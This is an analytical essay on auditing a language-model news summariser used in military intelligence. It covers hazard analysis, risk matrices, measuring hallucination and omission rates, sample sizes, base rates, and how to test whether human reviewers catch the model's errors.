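Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, tried the method on the most capable AI systems, using a hypothetical scenario from an earlier paper. In the scenario, an AI company uses a language-model agent for its own research and wants to stop the agent from leaking confidential code. The earlier paper had sketched a safety case, which is a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe. Mylius drew the control diagram, found several unsafe versions of each control action, and traced four of them back to their causes.

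Some of the causes were technical, such as a faulty reset command that nothing in the system checked. Others involved people, such as managers under commercial pressure who might delay a shutdown because the security staff lacked the authority to insist, or a human reviewer who might be talked into approving bad work. Mylius argues that unstructured methods may miss causes like these. He notes that AI companies' published safety frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts but no systematic way to find hazards.

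The study is weaker evidence for that comparison than it may seem. The safety case it improved on was a sketch, not intended to be exhaustive, and nobody ran an expert workshop on the same scenario for comparison. Mylius acknowledges that other systematic methods might reach similar results. His study does show that STPA can identify human and organisational causes in an AI system, at least on paper.

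Another objection to STPA is the effort it takes. Mylius replies that a team can start small, and cites a trial at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. They found defects, and finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The trial concerned the reliability of online services, so it is better evidence of how much effort STPA takes than of how well it works for language models.

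STPA does not estimate how often anything happens, so it cannot replace the matrix. The auditors of the summariser could use STPA to find hazards and the matrix to decide which to deal with first.

### Three hazards worked through

The table applies the military matrix to three hazards of the summariser. All the figures are invented. They are based on one ship's analysts receiving 200 summaries a day for 180 days, or 36,000 per deployment. Frequency is the expected number of mishaps per deployment.

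| | Missed threat | Invented threat | Mistranslated name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Analysts plan from a summary that omits a real threat | Analysts receive a warning that the article does not support | Analysts receive a summary that names the wrong person |
| Source | The model drops details when it shortens a text | The model writes a sentence with no basis in its input | The model turns an unfamiliar name into a familiar one |
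| Trigger | An article mentions a sea mine only in its last line | An article describes a naval parade | An article names a fisherman whose name resembles a militant's |
| Effect | A landing craft hits the mine and Marines die | A patrol fires on the crowd and civilians die | Troops search the fisherman's house and he is permanently injured |
| Severity | 1 Catastrophic | 1 Catastrophic | 2 Critical |
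| Mishaps per deployment | 0.025 | 0.0072 | 0.0009 |
| First rating | 1B, High | 1C, High | 2D, Medium |
| Mitigation | A keyword search sends any article that contains words such as "mine" to an analyst | Software blocks any flag without a matching sentence in the article | The screen shows the original spelling and checks it against a list of known names |
| Mishaps after a tenfold reduction | 0.0025 | 0.00072 | 0.00009 |
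| Second rating | 1C, High | 1D, Serious | 2D, Medium |

The figure for the invented threat is a product of five numbers. Suppose one summary in 1,000 invents a threat, analysts fail to catch one in five of these, one in 100 of the uncaught warnings leads to an armed response, and one in ten of those responses kills someone. For 36,000 summaries, this gives:

36,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/5 × 1/100 × 1/10 = 0.0072

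That is about one fatal mishap in 139 deployments, which falls in the "occasional" band.

The other two estimates work the same way. For the missed threat, the table's assumptions are that 100 articles in a deployment describe a real threat, the summary omits the threat in one case out of 20, no other source warns the unit in one of every ten such cases, and one unannounced threat in 20 kills someone. For the wrong name, the assumptions are that one summary in 100 gets a name wrong, one such error in ten concerns a suspected threat, analysts miss half of these errors, one missed error in 1,000 leads to a search, and one search in 20 causes a permanent injury.

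The severity of the third hazard depends on the scope of the audit. If planners used the summaries to choose targets, a wrong name could get someone killed, and the hazard would move to category 1. If troops only detained the man overnight by mistake, his detention would not clearly fit any of the military categories. It would probably count as Major under OpenAI's categories, because it is a consequential error that affects a few people.

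### Is the ranking too precise?

The auditors can measure how often the summariser invents a threat and test how many invented threats the analysts catch. They have no good way to measure how often an uncaught warning leads to an armed response, or how often such a response kills someone, so they have to guess both numbers. The rating depends on these guesses. For example, the hazard would be rated 1B if one uncaught warning in ten led to an armed response, but 1D if only one in 1,000 did.

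The choice of unit affects the rating just as much. The invented threat has about a one in five million chance of killing someone per summary, which makes it "improbable" and only a Medium risk, but the same figures make it a High risk when counted per deployment. The military appendix lets a programme count by flight hours, missile firings, years of service or the life of an item, so a supplier who wanted a better rating could get one by choosing a smaller unit.

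Critics can fairly object that a code such as 1C looks like a measurement but may be little more than a guess. The probability bands are also wide. "Remote" covers everything from one in a thousand to one in a million, so making the name error ten times rarer did not change its code. Khlaaf, who recommends the index, calls the probability of failure in AI systems an open problem and leaves how to determine likelihood to future research.

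Defenders of the matrix can reply that the Department of Defense never required numbers where none exist. It calls the verbal descriptions "necessary and appropriate" when data are missing, and it requires programmes to document any numerical definitions they use. Mylius argues that expert judgement may be the best method available when data are sparse and the possible harm is severe, because calculations can break down for events without precedent. The matrix also limits the harm from a bad guess about likelihood, because a hazard that could kill someone counts as at least a Medium risk however rare the team believes it to be.

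These replies justify using the matrix to decide what to work on first, but they do much less to justify declaring a system safe, because a tenfold error in one guess can move a hazard from High to Serious. The auditors could rate the invented threat as a range, 1B to 1D, state that they are counting per deployment, and mark which of the five numbers are guesses. Whoever has the authority to accept the risk could then see how much of the rating rests on evidence. The model's error rate is the first guess to replace, because the auditors can measure it before the ship sails.

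## Measuring how often a generative model is wrong

The risk rating for invented threats depended on a made-up error rate of one summary in 1,000. To replace it with a measured rate, the auditors have to settle what counts as one error, who decides the right answer and which articles to use in the test. Without these details, a buyer can learn very little from a supplier's claim of "98% accuracy".

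### What to count

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, tested a language model on a task much like the summariser's, turning transcripts of medical consultations into notes for the patient's record. They ran 18 experiments on a 2023 version of GPT-4, each with 25 consultations, and mostly varied the model's instructions between experiments. Two doctors checked each of the 450 notes against its transcript, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. All the authors worked for Tortus AI, a company developing a product of this kind.

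The doctors found hallucinations in 191 of the notes' 12,999 sentences, or 1.47%. Notes averaged about 29 sentences, so if the errors were randomly distributed, about 35% of notes would contain at least one. The same result could therefore be reported as 98.5% accuracy by sentence or as errors in about a third of notes.

Auditors should count errors in the unit that people act on. An analyst acts on a whole summary, so the rate of invented threats should be the share of summaries that contain one. For missed threats, the useful figure is the share of real threats that the summaries leave out.

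Omissions take more work to find than inventions because nothing in the summary points to them, so someone has to read the whole source. In Asgari's study, doctors went through 49,590 transcript sentences and marked 1,712 (3.45%) as relevant information missing from the notes. That percentage probably understates how often the model leaves out relevant information, since the total includes everything the doctor and patient said, even remarks that no good note would repeat.

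The doctors also rated an error as major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. They rated 84 of the hallucinations (44%) and 286 of the omissions (17%) as major. Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely to cause harm. This is true when comparing one hallucination with one omission, but the notes contained more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations. An audit that counted only hallucinations would therefore have missed most of the major errors.

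For the summariser, an error could count as major if it might change the warning an analyst sends. A wrong date for a parade would usually be minor, but reversing who attacked whom would be major. About 30% of the medical hallucinations were negations, in which the note contradicted a relevant fact, and one wrong "not" could do as much damage in a threat report. The auditors should report a separate rate for each type of major error, because in a combined rate, good results on dates could hide bad results on attackers.

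### Deciding what the right answer is

A summary can be faithful to its source and still be false. For this reason, *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from researchers at Meta and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, separates hallucination from factual error. If a newspaper wrongly reports a minefield and a model's summary repeats the report, the model has not hallucinated, and the audit should count the summary as correct. Analysts should decide whether to believe the newspaper.

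To build the reference answers, two fluent readers could each list the threats in an article before seeing the model's summary, so that its wording does not influence them. A third reader would settle any disagreements. The auditors should publish how often the first two disagreed. If, for one article in ten, they disagree about whether it describes any threat, a claimed error rate of one in 1,000 depends heavily on the third reader's opinions.

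Having people check a model's summaries is expensive. Asgari and colleagues paid doctors £5 for each note they checked. At that rate, having two people check each of 3,000 summaries would cost £30,000, and Tagalog linguists with security clearances would probably charge more.

Many evaluators save money by having another language model do the grading. Bang and colleagues found that their model grader judged correctness accurately 95.6% of the time. That is good enough to compare models that are wrong on a quarter or more of the questions, but not to measure the error rate of a summariser that is wrong once in 1,000 summaries. If the grader wrongly rejected 4.4% of the correct summaries, it would report about 44 false errors for every real one. People could recheck everything the grader rejected, but they would also need to check a random sample of what it accepted to estimate how many real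 errors it missed.

### Test cases the supplier has not seen

*Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, reviews 13 AI purchases by four US agencies, including the Department of Defense. It describes White House guidance from April 2025 on testing the AI that agencies buy. Under that guidance, an agency running an independent evaluation should use test data that the vendor cannot access and that resemble the data in actual use as closely as possible.

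A supplier who has seen the test articles can adjust the model until it handles them well, perhaps without meaning to cheat. Asgari and colleagues changed their instructions to the model after each result and retested it largely on the same consultations. In one series of experiments, major omissions fell from 61 to none, but some of that improvement may be specific to those consultations. Published test questions pose a similar problem because they can end up in a model's training data, so Bang and colleagues generate new questions for every evaluation.

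An example from GAO illustrates the need for realistic data. FEMA, the US disaster agency, used a model to assess storm and other damage from aerial images. Officials found that it had trouble distinguishing types of dwelling, and they expected it to do worse in regions unlike those in its training images. They did not document their feedback to the vendor on improving it, so colleagues using the same contract elsewhere might not have known about the weakness.

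To test the summariser, the auditors could draw articles at random from several months of the unit's own news feed, including the dull, badly scanned and repetitive ones. They should run the model on computers that the buyer controls. Sending the articles to the supplier's servers would give the supplier a copy, so the next audit would need a new set.

They also have to test the exact model version and instructions that the analysts will use, because even a change that seems sensible can increase errors. In one experiment, Asgari's team had GPT-4 extract a list of facts from each transcript before writing the note. There were 25 major hallucinations, up from four in an earlier experiment without this step.

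Officials at the US standards agency, NIST, told GAO that well-defined universal AI tests do not exist yet because AI services vary so much. Buyers therefore have to write their own requirements into the contract. Officials from Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for finding potential targets in imagery, said its early contracts lacked the requirements needed to hold vendors accountable. They have since been adding measures of model performance.

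### How many tests are enough

Suppose the summariser makes no errors in *n* tests. Its true error rate could still be above zero, because the auditors may have been lucky. If the true rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of *n* clean results is:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If auditors find no errors in *n* outputs, the 95% upper bound is the error rate *p* at which the chance of finding none would be 5%. For small error rates, this bound is very close to 3/*n*. To show that the model invents a threat in at most one summary in 1,000, the auditors therefore need about 3,000 summaries without an invented threat. If the true rate were higher than one in 1,000, they would get this result less than 5% of the time.

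Finding even a few errors makes the required sample much larger.

| Errors found | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Tests needed to show 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 6,300 |
| 3 | 7.8/*n* | 7,800 |

Auditors should fix the number of tests before they start. A team that keeps adding tests until the figures look good enough will approve some models that it should reject.

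These numbers are large compared with most published tests. The experiment in which Asgari's team found no major omissions covered only 25 notes, so its result is compatible with a major omission in as many as 11% of notes. Testing 500 articles for each language and type of source could show at best that the error rate is below six in 1,000. Showing that it is below one in 1,000 for Korean, Tagalog and Indonesian separately would take 9,000 summaries without an error.

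The formula also assumes that the tests are independent, and this is easy to get wrong. Imagine that a supplier runs ten articles through the model 300 times each and reports 3,000 clean tests. An article that the model summarises correctly once will usually come out right again, so most of the repeats add little. Statisticians allow for this with an effective sample size:

effective tests = total tests ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

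Here *m* is the number of runs per article and *r* is how strongly the results for one article resemble each other, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (always the same). If *r* is 0.5, the supplier's 3,000 runs give about as much information as 20 independent tests, and the upper bound on the error rate is about 14%. If *r* is 1, every run on an article gives the same result, and the 3,000 runs give only as much information as ten tests.

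Running a model repeatedly on the same article can reveal rare errors. For example, it might invent a threat in one run out of 50, which a single run would probably miss. But to estimate the overall error rate, auditors should run many articles a few times each rather than a few articles many times. They should also remove near-duplicates, because twenty reprints of one agency story provide roughly one test. The 12,999 sentences in the medical study have the same weakness, since they came from a small number of consultations and the errors in one note may share a cause.

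### Rare threats and false alarms

Most news articles do not describe a threat, which greatly affects how often a flag is right. Suppose a headquarters receives 1,000 reports a day, and 20 contain real threats. The summariser detects 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the other reports.

| | Real threat | No threat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 931 | 933 |
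| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 67 flags (27%) are correct. An analyst who trusts a flag because the tool "detects 90% of threats" will be wrong nearly three times out of four. The two missed threats are among the 933 unflagged reports, which analysts may not have time to read.

Overall accuracy is a poor guide here. The tool classifies 949 of the 1,000 reports correctly (94.9%), but a tool that never flagged anything would be 98% accurate and miss every threat.

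A supplier could make the same model look much better by testing it on 500 reports with threats and 500 without. It would then produce 450 correct flags and 25 false ones, so about 95% of its flags would be right. The higher figure would come entirely from raising the share of real threats in the test from 2% to 50%. That share can change in actual use too. In a crisis with 200 real threats a day, about 82% of the flags would be correct.

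Auditors should therefore ask for the detection rate and the false-alarm rate separately, along with the share of cases expected to be threats in use. Developers can usually improve one rate by changing the tool's threshold for flagging, but this makes the other worse. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% would make about 65% of the flags correct, but only if the detection rate stayed at 90%.

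Detection is also hard to measure when threats are rare. A random sample of 3,000 reports would contain about 60 real threats. If the summariser caught 54 of them, the true detection rate could plausibly be between about 80% and 95%. The auditors could narrow this range by adding older reports that are known to contain threats. They would have to exclude these reports when calculating the share of flags that are correct, because the extra threats would inflate it.

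### Why a count of findings is not a rate

In January 2025, the Pentagon's AI office issued a press release with the results of a red-teaming exercise in military medicine (*CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine*, Dark Reading, 2025). Humane Intelligence, a company that organises such evaluations, ran the exercise with the military health agency. More than 200 participants, including clinicians and health analysts, tested three popular language models on two possible uses, summarising clinical notes and giving medical advice through a chatbot. They reported over 800 potential vulnerabilities and biases.

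The announcement does not give the number of attempts, so the error rate cannot be calculated from the 800 problems found. The rate would be 20% if each of 200 participants had tried 20 prompts, and 2% if each had tried 200. The total also combines three models and two uses, so it cannot show which model was safest for summarising notes.

Knowing the number of attempts would still not give the error rate in ordinary use, because red-teamers choose inputs likely to make the model fail. Several people may report the same fault, and all of them may miss a fault that appears only in long, tedious records.

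The exercise is more useful as a source of hazards and test cases, and the Pentagon's office planned to turn its results into benchmark datasets. Auditors of the summariser could use red-team findings in the same way. If red-teamers found that the model took sarcastic editorials literally, the auditors could calculate a rate for this error by counting the sarcastic editorials in a random month of the news feed and measuring how often the model misreads them.

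### Errors that pass from one stage to the next

A summary can also become the input to other software. *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an interactive report that Airwars published with the AI Now Institute in July 2026, follows a fictional attack through six stages: collecting data, surveillance, identification, choosing a target, the strike and the assessment afterwards. In the story, algorithms scan satellite images for unusual activity and flag twelve sites as potential targets in a month, including a disused community centre where unmarked trucks come and go. Airwars presents military AI as a set of overlapping algorithms rather than one system, and warns that faulty sensors and mislabelled data can make them less reliable.

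The summariser could also be part of this story. It processes a local article about food deliveries to the centre and describes them as arms deliveries. The surveillance software then starts monitoring the building, and every truck it records looks like further evidence. By the time an officer considers the centre as a target, the file contains weeks of observations, and nobody in the later stages has read the article.

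If each of six stages is right 95% of the time when it receives correct input, the chance that all six are right is:

0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74

About one case in four therefore contains at least one error. For the whole chain to be right 95% of the time, each stage would have to be right about 99.1% of the time.

This calculation assumes the errors are independent, which they may not be in practice. If the stages tend to fail on the same difficult cases, more cases pass through without error. The whole chain is right 95% of the time if all six stages always fail together and 70% of the time if no two ever fail on the same case, so the 74% figure is near the low end of the possible range.

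Shared errors do more damage when one system is supposed to check another. Suppose two models each miss 10% of threats. If their errors are independent, both miss the same threat only 1% of the time. If both learned from similar text and struggle with the same dialect, they could both miss the same threat nearly 10% of the time, and the second model would add almost no protection. The community centre case has a related problem, because the surveillance only began as a result of the summary, so the two don't independently confirm each other, even though they appear to.

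Auditors can avoid guessing at these correlations by sending test articles through the whole chain and comparing the final output with the originals. They should also give the later stages deliberately wrong inputs to see whether any of them catch the errors.

### Are generative models too inaccurate for precision work?

Khlaaf, now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, thinks language models are far too unreliable to help choose targets. In an August 2026 interview, Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, she put the baseline accuracy of AI used in warfare at "30 to 60%" and compared using such systems to indiscriminate targeting. She gave no source for the range. Her main example came from an Associated Press investigation into the Israeli military's use of language models to translate intercepted Arabic. A model interpreted a word for "payment" as "payload", and people were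 added to a target list as a result, though someone caught the mistake.

A figure of 50%, near the middle of her range, could mean very different things. At the headquarters with 20 real threats in 1,000 reports, a tool that detected half of the threats and wrongly flagged half of the other reports would produce 10 correct flags and 490 false ones, which is no better than tossing a coin. If instead half of the tool's flags were correct and it still detected 90% of the threats, it would produce 18 correct flags and 18 false ones, far fewer than the 49 false flags from the tool in the table.

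Some published error rates are close to 50%, but for other tasks. Bang and colleagues tested 13 models, all from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-4o, two Claude 3 models and several versions of Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral. In one test, the models had to answer 5,000 short questions drawn from Wikipedia from memory. GPT-4o was wrong on 45% of the questions it attempted. The largest Llama model had the lowest error rate, 27%, but declined to answer more than half. A small Qwen model had the highest, 85%.

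Another test used questions about things that do not exist, such as invented species and medicines. A small Mistral model treated them as real about 95% of the time. This result and the 85% both came from small models that anyone could download, but a 2026 article on the defence site War on the Rocks attributes them to "frontier models", meaning the most capable ones.

Models do much better when given the source text. Bang and colleagues also report December 2024 results from a public ranking of models on summarising news articles. GPT-4o hallucinated in 1.5% of its summaries, one-thirtieth of its error rate on the memory questions, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 4.6%. These results are more relevant to the summariser than the memory test is, and they don't support a general figure of 50%.

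These results are also not strong evidence that the summariser would be safe. The articles came from CNN and the Daily Mail, another model did the grading, and the score does not penalise omissions. Bang and colleagues also describe a separate benchmark on which models often relied on common knowledge when the source text contradicted it. This is a worrying fault in an intelligence tool, because analysts most need an accurate summary when the news is surprising.

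Medical results vary even more widely. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, which proposes a reporting checklist for such studies, cites a review of 30 of them in which hallucination rates ranged from 1.47% to 61.6%. Only two of the 30 tested the model on data from an outside institution, and 87% covered only English text. For the harder task of recommending treatment after a stroke, *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* reports a mean hallucination rate of 33.6% for models working alone and 20.6% for several working together. An auditor therefore can't infer much about a product's error rate just from knowing that it uses a language model.

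The best-known military accuracy figure is for recognising objects in imagery, not for a language model. According to War on the Rocks, as of 2024 Maven correctly identified 60% of objects in evaluations by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, while human analysts identified 84%. Those figures are old, and the article says that nobody outside the programme can tell whether the gap has since closed, widened or reversed. The Pentagon has meanwhile added a language model to Maven and used it in the 2026 campaign against Iran.

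Later work on Maven examines its consequences instead. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, reports no evidence that the programme reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The investigation, which Airwars published as *Maven's dawn*, covers early uses of military AI in Somalia. It is evidence against the claim that AI had made strikes safer there, but it does not give a new recognition rate. Deaths also depend on how many strikes a military carries out, where, and what its commanders allow.

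Suppliers can fairly reply that models have improved. Asgari and colleagues used a model from 2023, and Bang and colleagues tested nothing newer than 2024, so neither study measures what a buyer would get in 2026. The medical studies offer some evidence of progress. In an earlier study that also used mock consultations, an older model called BART averaged 3.9 errors and 6.6 omissions per note. In the best of Asgari's experiments on structured notes, GPT-4 produced three hallucinations and 54 omissions in 25 notes, or about 0.1 and 2.2 per note. The two teams may have counted differently, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The current model would still need to be tested on Tagalog news, because progress on medical notes doesn't show how accurate it is on that task.

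Suppliers can also argue that the fair comparison is with people, who make mistakes too. The same earlier study found that notes written by humans averaged one error and four omissions, and Asgari and colleagues conclude that their best versions did better. But in their own comparison, clinicians' notes had slightly more hallucinations than the model's and fewer omissions.

Other comparisons have conflicting results. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* cites a study in which 45% of the model's summaries were as good as those of medical experts and 36% were better. But in *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, physicians' notes scored higher than the model's on a five-point scale for correctness (4.90 against 4.52) and patient safety (4.50 against 4.06).

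Comparing error rates on the same documents can understate how useful a model is. If the headquarters' analysts have time to read only 200 of the 1,000 daily reports, chosen at random, they will see about four of the 20 real threats. A summariser that detects 18 could be a large improvement even if it makes more mistakes per report than the analysts do.

Comparing a model's error rate with that of human analysts can also be unfair to the analysts, because one analyst may notice what another has missed, while a model that misreads a Tagalog idiom will misread it on every ship that uses the same version.

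Khlaaf's percentage therefore poorly describes how well models summarise, but her doubts about using them for precision work do not depend on it. Even at GPT-4o's rate of 1.5%, a headquarters with 1,000 reports a day would receive about 15 summaries containing something the source does not support. Most of these errors might be harmless, but if even one in 15 invented a threat, that would be one summary in 1,000, the most that the claim under audit allows. Whether that limit is acceptable depends on what happens after an error, including how many errors the analysts catch.

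## Testing whether human reviewers catch the errors

A supplier whose tool produces 49 false flags a day will probably point out that an analyst reviews each flag before anyone acts on it. If the analysts reject 80% of the false flags, about 10 a day still get through. The analysts also never see the two real threats that the tool missed, because they review only the reports it flags.

The analysts will also reject some correct flags. If they reject 10% of the 18 correct ones, they pass on about 16 correct flags and 10 false ones. The share of correct flags rises from 27% to 62%, but the number of missed threats also rises, from two to about four.

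Both percentages are hypothetical. The earlier risk rating for invented threats also assumed that analysts would catch 80%. If they caught only 20%, the expected number of fatal mishaps per deployment would rise from 0.0072 to 0.0288, and the rating would go from 1C to 1B. Auditors should therefore give a reviewer no credit in the rating until they have measured how many errors the reviewer catches. They have to test the person and the system together, because an analyst may spot an error when the original article is on the screen and miss it when it isn't.

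### What the reviewer is there to do

In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) define the human in the loop as an individual involved in one particular algorithmic decision. They complain that policymakers who require such a person rarely explain what the person should achieve, which makes it impossible to tell whether the requirement has worked. They list nine roles for the person, which the table applies to the summariser. The last column gives the evidence an auditor could reasonably ask for.

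| Role | What the analyst is there for | Evidence an auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Rejecting false flags and allowing for context or bias | The share of known errors the analyst catches, and proof that a rejection stops the warning |
| Resilience | Taking over when the tool breaks down | A drill in which the tool fails and the analysts carry on without it |
| Justificatory | Giving the commander reasons for a warning | Reasons that match the original article |
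| Dignitary | Making sure that a person considers anyone named as a threat | Records of individual consideration |
| Accountability | Answering for a wrong warning | The authority, information and time to have decided otherwise |
| Stand-in | Showing that the unit has done something about the risk | Nothing here could lower a risk rating |
| Friction | Slowing the process down | The length of the delay, and how often someone uses it to stop a bad warning |
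| "Warm body" | Keeping the analyst's job | The analyst's presence, which is not evidence of safety |
| Interface | Explaining the output to people who do not use the tool | A check that commanders understand what the article reported |

One analyst can fill several of these roles, which require different powers. Crootof and colleagues explain that someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result, while someone who gives reasons needs insight into the machine's decision but not the power to change it. They also warn that professionals who want to keep their jobs may describe a warm-body role as a corrective one. An auditor should get the intended role in writing before testing it.

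Holding a person accountable for a system's errors can hide a bad design. In 2017 the destroyer USS John McCain collided with another vessel, and ten sailors died. Its new navigation system was prone to errors, so the captain used it in manual mode. He did not know that this removed safeguards and let helmsmen transfer steering control without realising it. The notice showing which station was steering was so small that neither helmsman saw the mix-up. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to a modified version of the same system. An analyst who signs off forty summaries an hour without seeing the originals could take the blame in the same way.

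Even a reviewer whose job is to correct errors may leave many uncorrected. Michigan used software that accused people of unemployment fraud and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds without human involvement. An audit found that 93% of these accusations were wrong. Where a human reviewer took part, 44% were still wrong, which is too many for the process to be safe. The two sets of cases may have differed in other ways, so the difference between the two rates does not measure the effect of review.

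### What experiments have found

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research that divides the resulting mistakes into two kinds. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as when an analyst passes on a report that the system wrongly flagged. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine did not point it out, as when nobody reads an unflagged report about a sea mine.

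The bias can be very strong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. If experience made a similar difference among intelligence analysts, a test on the most senior ones would overstate how many errors a junior night shift would catch.

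*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a planned trial to measure automation bias among physicians using the language model ChatGPT-4o. According to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the trial ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025, and the physicians had training in AI and could choose whether to consult the model. Each worked through six cases. Half the physicians got advice without errors, and the other half got advice with deliberate errors in three cases. AI-Rx, a medical newsletter, reports average diagnostic accuracy of 84.9% in the first group and 73.3% in the second.

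Wrong advice clearly hurt performance. But both groups had the model's advice, so the trial cannot show whether either group would have done better without it. The advice was also wrong in half of the second group's cases, a far higher error rate than a military should accept in any tool it buys.

The main military experiment has a more encouraging result. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a survey in which 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, identified a target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. It compares them with 702 members of the public in nine countries, of similar age and education, who had done the same task. The cadets showed less automation bias, and their trust in the algorithm better matched its reliability.

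Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the difference, but acknowledge they cannot prove it. The cadets were volunteers who spent a median of 12 minutes on the survey for a little course credit, in conditions very different from a night watch on a ship. The experiment also covered only errors of commission and did not test whether anyone would notice a threat that the algorithm had left out.

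Another reason for caution about this result is that everyone in the West Point experiment had to decide before seeing the advice, whereas analysts who use the summariser see the flag first. *Trusting the Tool* cites research showing that deciding first reduces over-reliance. The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) also made their own estimates first, and wrong AI advice overturned a correct judgement in only 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. The 560 include assessments in which the advice was right, so the rate among wrong suggestions must have been higher. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it seemed to push the pathologists' answers further from the truth.

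*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine gave online workers tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. When experts did work that resembled their own, the bias was much weaker or absent. The mammogram study shows that experts can show the bias too, but these results are a good reason for auditors to test the analysts who will use the tool.

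### Planting errors in ordinary work

Auditors can measure how many errors the analysts catch by planting known errors in their normal queue. The best errors to plant are mistakes the model made in the earlier accuracy tests, because errors an auditor invents may be easier to spot. The analysts should know that they will be tested, but not when or on which summaries. Someone outside the team keeps a list of the planted errors and intercepts any that an analyst approves, so that no false warning reaches the commander.

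The planted errors should be rare. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varies. If a third of the summaries were wrong, the analysts would soon become suspicious and check more carefully than they would at sea.

Testing takes longer when errors are rare. If one in every 50 summaries contains a planted error, a test with 100 errors requires 5,000 summaries. Ten analysts who each review 40 summaries an hour would need 12.5 hours each. If they caught 80 of the 100 errors, the true catch rate would probably be between 71% and 87%. The real uncertainty is somewhat larger, because one careless analyst can miss many of the errors.

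The auditors need to report what share of false flags the analysts reject, what share of missed threats they find, and what share of correct flags they wrongly reject. Without the last figure, an analyst who rejected everything would get a perfect score on false flags. Wrongly rejecting a machine's output can kill people. In 1988 the combat system of the USS Vincennes correctly identified an aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and shot down Iran Air Flight 655.

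To test whether analysts catch threats the tool missed, the auditors add reports that contain real threats but have no flag. If nobody opens unflagged reports, the analysts will find none of these threats, however skilled they are. The headquarters could have analysts read a random tenth of the 933 unflagged reports. That would uncover one missed threat every five days on average. This is poor protection, but it would show whether the tool had started missing more.

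The auditors should then vary the working conditions. They could randomly assign analysts to shifts of 20, 40 or 80 summaries an hour and see where performance drops. They could also show half the analysts a wrong flag marked "95% confident" and the other half the same flag with no figure. If the figure makes analysts accept more errors, the supplier should remove it. A summariser that requires a written justification to reject a flag, but only one click to accept it, would also encourage analysts to accept errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people corrected fewer of an AI system's errors when correcting them took extra work.

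Some analysts should work without the tool, reading the original articles for the same length of time. This comparison can show that the tool improves accuracy overall, even if its errors mislead people. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of people reading X-ray images, accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points after AI feedback when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. If those effects held for an AI that was wrong one time in five, readers would still gain about 10 points overall. Students lost 9.6 points when the AI was wrong, so an average over all readers would understate the harm to beginners. An overall gain could also hide a few very serious errors.

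Finally, the auditors should check that analysts can open the original article and read its language, even when the ship's connection is down. An analyst who doesn't know Tagalog can judge only whether the summary sounds plausible, and language models are good at writing plausible text. In the survey behind *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, clinicians reported checking about 70% of AI-drafted text on average, and those who trusted the tools more checked less. People may overestimate how carefully they check, so the software should log how often analysts open the original.

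### A thousand decisions an hour

The time available for review depends on how many decisions a unit expects to make. The US Army has a goal of 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, which writers often mention alongside the claim that 20 soldiers can do the work of 2,000.

Both figures seem to come from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, August 2024), which describes how the 18th Airborne Corps developed the Maven Smart System, software for finding and choosing targets. Probasco wrote that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people had matched the performance of one from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 staff. She also wrote that Army leaders hoped the system would let firing units make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" in an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. She drew on interviews and on watching an exercise, and deliberately left out details of the system's use.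 She does not report how many of the cell's decisions were correct.

If 20 people made 1,000 decisions in an hour, each decision would get:

20 × 3,600 seconds ÷ 1,000 = 72 seconds

This combines two figures that Probasco gave separately. She did not say that the same 20 people would make the 1,000 decisions. It also assumes that one person handles each decision and that all 20 people do nothing else. Each decision would get 36 seconds if two people had to agree on it, or 18 seconds if only five of the 20 made decisions.

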